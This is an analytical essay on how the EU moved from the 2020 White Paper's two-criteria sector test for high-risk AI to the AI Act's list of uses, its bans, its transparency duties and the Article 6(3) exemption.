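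The White Paper also had no class of banned AI, although both the Data Ethics Commission and the Expert Group had called for bans. It classed even remote biometric identification in public places as high-risk, so the practice was allowed if it met the requirements and complied with data protection law. But the Commission promised a European debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify it, so a ban was still possible.

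## What did the consultation say, and why did the Commission give up the sector test?

The Commission opened a public consultation on 19 February 2020, the day it published the White Paper, and closed it on 14 June. Its online survey covered three topics: support for the uptake of AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. People could also send in position papers.

Official counts of the replies differ. The Commission counted over 1,250 in its summary report of July 2020, which includes both surveys and stand-alone position papers, according to AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020). Later documents give 1,215. The stand-alone papers seem to explain the difference, since the memorandum that accompanied the 2021 proposal lists 1,215 contributions and mentions more than 50 papers from people who had not filled in the survey, which together exceed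 1,250. The 1,215 came from 406 individuals, 352 companies and business associations, 160 civil society organisations, 152 academic institutions, 73 public authorities and 72 others.

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe them and not the European public. Some had help, such as the answers that the digital rights network EDRi proposed in its guide, *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020). Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a questionnaire from five German banking associations that together represent about 1,700 banks, but it counts as one reply, the same as a form from one person.

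### Where the groups differed

The European Commission's study of the policy options, *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), breaks down many of the answers by group.

| Question | All respondents | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| What form should the rules take? | 42% wanted a new framework, 33% thought changes to existing law could suffice, 3% found current law sufficient | 16% of small and medium-sized companies found current law sufficient, but only 2% of academic institutions and almost no civil society organisations |
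| Should new duties apply only to high-risk AI? | 42.5% agreed, 30.6% doubted it | Small and medium-sized companies agreed by 51% to 21%; more civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it |
| What about remote biometric identification in public spaces? | 28% wanted a general ban, 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation first, 15% would allow it in certain cases | 55.4% of citizens and 29.5% of civil society wanted a ban; 30.2% of business had no opinion |
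| When should checks take place? | 62% wanted them both before and after a system reaches the market | Business preferred self-assessment to outside checks as its second choice |

These figures don't all fit together. Three per cent of 1,215 is about 36 respondents. There were roughly 90 small and medium-sized companies, and 16% of those would be about 15 respondents, or some 40% of the 36. But in the impact assessment, such companies make up only 13% of the respondents who found current law sufficient. At least one of the percentages must have a different base, so small gaps between groups are weak evidence of real differences.

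The sentence reporting citizens' views on biometric identification is clumsily worded, but it most naturally means that 55.4% of them wanted a ban. If so, citizens cast around 225 of the roughly 340 votes for one. Despite their public campaigns, civil society organisations chose specific EU rules (36.2%) more often than a ban.

The answers on fundamental rights are also easy to overread. The survey asked how important people found various concerns, and 90% rated possible violations of these rights through AI important or very important. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a note for the legal journal eucrim, made a stronger claim, reporting that 90% of participants feared such violations.

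### Objections to the two-criteria test

Respondents could support limiting the rules to high-risk AI without accepting the White Paper's test for it, which required both a listed sector and a risky use. In the Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, ministers agreed that the definition should be easy to understand and that this one was, but warned that its simplicity could cause trouble with complex uses. In a June 2020 opinion, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considered the Commission's notion of high risk too narrow to protect people's fundamental rights. A dangerous use in an unlisted sector would escape the high-risk rules unless someone had thought of an exception for it.

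The German government wanted more than two risk classes, while others disliked leaving the lower class alone. The digital rights organisation Access Now asked for mandatory human rights impact assessments and public registers of AI systems in its *Submission to the Consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020). Several civil society organisations also feared that low-risk applications would become a loophole, partly because if only high-risk systems needed a careful assessment, someone would have to decide that a system was low-risk before anybody had looked at it carefully.

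Businesses argued for a narrow scope on the grounds that rules cost money and most AI does little harm. At least 14% of small and medium-sized companies and 13% of large ones raised compliance costs in their position papers. At least 19 of the 408 papers that the Commission analysed warned against excessive burdens, and at least 12 stressed the benefits that regulation might hold back. However, more than three quarters of companies did not explicitly mention costs.

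The Commission's own estimates supported the argument better. They put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 4%. If every AI system in the EU had to comply, the total could reach €3 billion in 2025. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk, which would reduce the total to between €150 million and €450 million. These estimates deserve some caution, since the Commission's internal reviewers still complained in March 2021 that it had not clearly justified the cost levels or given their sources.

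### From sectors to a list of uses

The sector test became optional as early as July 2020, when the Commission published an inception impact assessment, a short outline of the policies it planned to study. Wahl counted four options in it, from soft law to binding requirements. For a law limited to high-risk AI, the Commission wrote that it could use the White Paper's two criteria or define high risk another way. The assessment received more than 130 comments.

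The European Parliament stayed closer to the White Paper. Its resolution of 20 October 2020 on the ethics of AI proposed exhaustive lists of high-risk sectors and high-risk uses, and a system had to match both to count as high-risk. Parliament filled some of the White Paper's gaps by adding sectors such as finance, education and employment, and its list of uses included granting loans and recruiting staff. But employment is not a branch of the economy, since supermarkets and hospitals alike employ people. By including it, Parliament had already made its list of sectors partly a list of uses.

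On 18 November, the Commission sent a draft of its full impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such studies before a proposal can go ahead. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) records that the Board rejected the draft after a meeting in December. Among other things, the Board wanted better reasons for the definition and list of high-risk systems, and asked how a list that kept changing could give companies legal certainty. It also wanted officials to make better use of the consultation, including minority views. The Board approved a revised version in March 2021.

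The final impact assessment compared five options with doing nothing:

| Option | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Set up a voluntary EU label |
| 2 | Regulate particular uses one at a time, in separate laws |
| 3 | Set binding requirements for high-risk AI in one law for all sectors |
| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI to option 3 |
| 4 | Apply the requirements of option 3 to all AI |

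The Commission chose option 3+. It was unsure how many companies would apply for a label, and expected separate laws to produce conflicting definitions and duties. Option 4 would have imposed costs on many systems where regulation would add little trust. The codes of conduct replaced the White Paper's voluntary label for lower-risk AI. The Commission now considered that label too complex and costly for small firms, and easy to confuse with the CE mark on regulated products. In the consultation, 50.5% of respondents had found the label useful and 34% had disagreed.

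Options 3 and 3+ still needed a way to identify high-risk AI, and the Commission explained in a footnote why it would not use sectors. It wrote that broad sectors "are not really helpful to identify specific high risk use cases". A high-risk sector such as justice can include low-risk applications such as document management, and high-risk applications can also occur in sectors that count as low-risk.

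The justice example is a weak argument against the White Paper, whose test would have handled it. A court's filing software belongs to a listed sector, but it fails the second criterion if its use creates no significant risk. The other half of the footnote is a much stronger argument. Because a system had to meet both criteria, the sector list could only remove systems from the high-risk category. The second criterion already excluded harmless uses, so the only additional systems the list removed were dangerous ones that should have stayed in. The list's only benefit was certainty for companies, and a list of specific uses can provide more of it.

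The critics had identified the sector test's weakness, but there is no direct evidence that they persuaded the Commission to drop it. The Commission used the consultation responses as one source of candidates for its new list, but the footnote cites no objection from them. In the memorandum to the proposal, the Commission even reported that respondents wanted risks assessed sector by sector and case by case.

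### Two routes to high-risk

The replacement for the sector test treats products separately from other AI. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if EU safety law already requires an outside body to check that product. This rule covers many medical devices, for example, and means the legislator does not have to assess their dangers again.

For other systems, the Commission proposed a list of uses. To draw it up, it started from 132 examples in a draft report by the international standards body ISO, added others from Parliament, the consultation and further research, and screened them with ten criteria. They fall into four groups:

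- **Use so far:** how widely people use the system or soon will, and whether it has already caused harm or serious concern.
- **Size of the harm:** how badly it could affect people, whether it could affect many people or whole groups, and whether it could cause several kinds of harm at once.
- **Position of the people affected:** whether they depend on the result or can opt out, whether they are vulnerable in relation to whoever uses the system, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome.
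- **Existing law:** whether people have effective remedies, and how far EU law already prevents or reduces the risk.

The criteria have no weights and no passing score, so two careful people could apply them to the same system and disagree. The Commission also conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. These weaknesses would matter more if each company had to apply the criteria itself, but the legislator applies them and companies check the resulting list. The Commission considered leaving the assessment to companies, which might have caught dangerous uses missing from the list, but rejected this option because companies would face too much uncertainty and cost.

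The list included creditworthiness assessments, whether the lender is a bank or a furniture shop, which settled the hardest case under the White Paper. It also covered recruitment, which therefore no longer needed an exception. It did not include booking hospital appointments.

Sectors did not disappear completely, though. The adopted Act lists high-risk uses under eight headings, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call "broad areas". Some, such as education and law enforcement, look very much like sectors. Belonging to one of these areas does not make a system high-risk, but the Commission can add uses to the list by itself only within them. Personalised pricing in ordinary shops does not obviously fit any of the eight, so adding it would probably require an amendment to the Act.

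### Where the bans and the transparency duties came in

The White Paper had no category of banned practices, but the draft that the Scrutiny Board saw in November 2020 already contained four. The Board asked the Commission to give a firm justification for choosing them. In January 2021, more than 60 civil society organisations published an open letter demanding red lines, and the Commission cited it in the final impact assessment. The letter may have strengthened the case for bans, but it could not have prompted the original four, which were already in the November draft.

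In the final version, the Commission first described the bans as separate laws under option 2 and then carried them over into options 3, 3+ and 4. The bans covered harmful manipulation through techniques people are not conscious of, the exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, general-purpose social scoring by public authorities, and certain uses of remote biometric identification in public spaces. The Commission cited the Expert Group's 2019 recommendation and the open letter on social scoring.

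The Commission remained undecided on facial recognition for longer than the headlines of January 2020 suggested. A ban was still possible in September 2020, according to Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn’t completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*. The Commission eventually rejected a complete ban because it would prevent uses such as responding to an imminent terrorist threat. It also rejected relying on the high-risk requirements alone, which it thought would leave too much room for abuse. It compromised by prohibiting some uses and putting strict conditions on others.

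The Commission considered campaigners' calls to ban predictive policing and the use of AI in border control, the allocation of social benefits and individual risk assessments in criminal law, but decided that the high-risk requirements could make such systems acceptable. It left the micro-targeting of voters and consumers mainly to the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The Commission also rejected Access Now's proposal for a human rights impact assessment, on the grounds that many users of high-risk AI already had to assess the effects on data protection. Parliament and the member states later added a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies and some private ones.

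The same impact assessment introduced the transparency duties. The Commission separated the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot from the high-risk requirements, and added a duty to label deep fakes, meaning realistic but artificial images, sound or video. It reasoned that people might otherwise be deceived and that existing law did not deal with this effectively.

This created a third option between the high-risk requirements and no requirements, but it only partly met the German request for finer gradations. The duties depend on whether a system could mislead people about what they are seeing or talking to, not on whether its risk is moderate. A high-risk system may also have to meet them. The duties add nothing new for personalised pricing, which was at Level 3 of the German pyramid.

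### Does Article 6(3) bring back the second criterion?

A list of uses can also catch harmless systems, such as the program for booking job interviews that the White Paper would have covered. The 2021 proposal did not clearly solve this problem, since it listed recruitment without a general exemption for trivial tasks. Parliament and the member states added such an exemption during the negotiations, as Article 6(3).

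Under this provision, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the draft guidelines, the provider must show that at least one of four conditions applies: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review, or does preparatory work. The interview scheduler would probably meet the first condition.

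The two rules can be set side by side, leaving out the products route:

White Paper: high-risk = (listed sector AND risky use) OR exception

AI Act: high-risk = listed use AND NOT exempt under Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) and the White Paper's second criterion both depend on what a system does within a category that the law already considers sensitive, and both can exclude a harmless system from the high-risk tier. In that sense, Article 6(3) restores part of the second criterion. It goes further in one respect, because the White Paper had no such exclusion for the uses it treated as exceptions.

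But the White Paper treated a system in a listed sector as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, whereas under the Act a listed system is high-risk unless its provider can show that it qualifies for the exemption. The provider can't qualify just by arguing that any mistakes would be small or rare, because the exemption's four conditions mostly concern how much the system contributes to a decision.

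A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, by the law firm William Fry, makes this point using the GDPR's definition of profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers will normally do this, so the exemption will seldom apply to the uses that worried people most in 2020. It is more useful for the scheduling and filing programs that support them.

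In its draft guidelines, the European Commission also tries to block some obvious ways around the rule. A provider can't escape the high-risk category merely by requiring a human to take part. It also can't escape by splitting one system into several harmless-looking modules if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

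The provider still makes the initial judgement, however, which revives an idea the Commission rejected in 2021, that companies should classify their own systems by general criteria. Article 6(3) lets them do so within much narrower limits, and William Fry notes that they must register the systems they exempt in an EU database. Providers therefore again have an incentive to judge their own risk low, and regulators will have to check whether software described as preparatory really is. Regulators have not yet had to do this under binding rules, because amendments to the Act have confirmed the Commission's proposed delay to December 2027 for listed uses, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.
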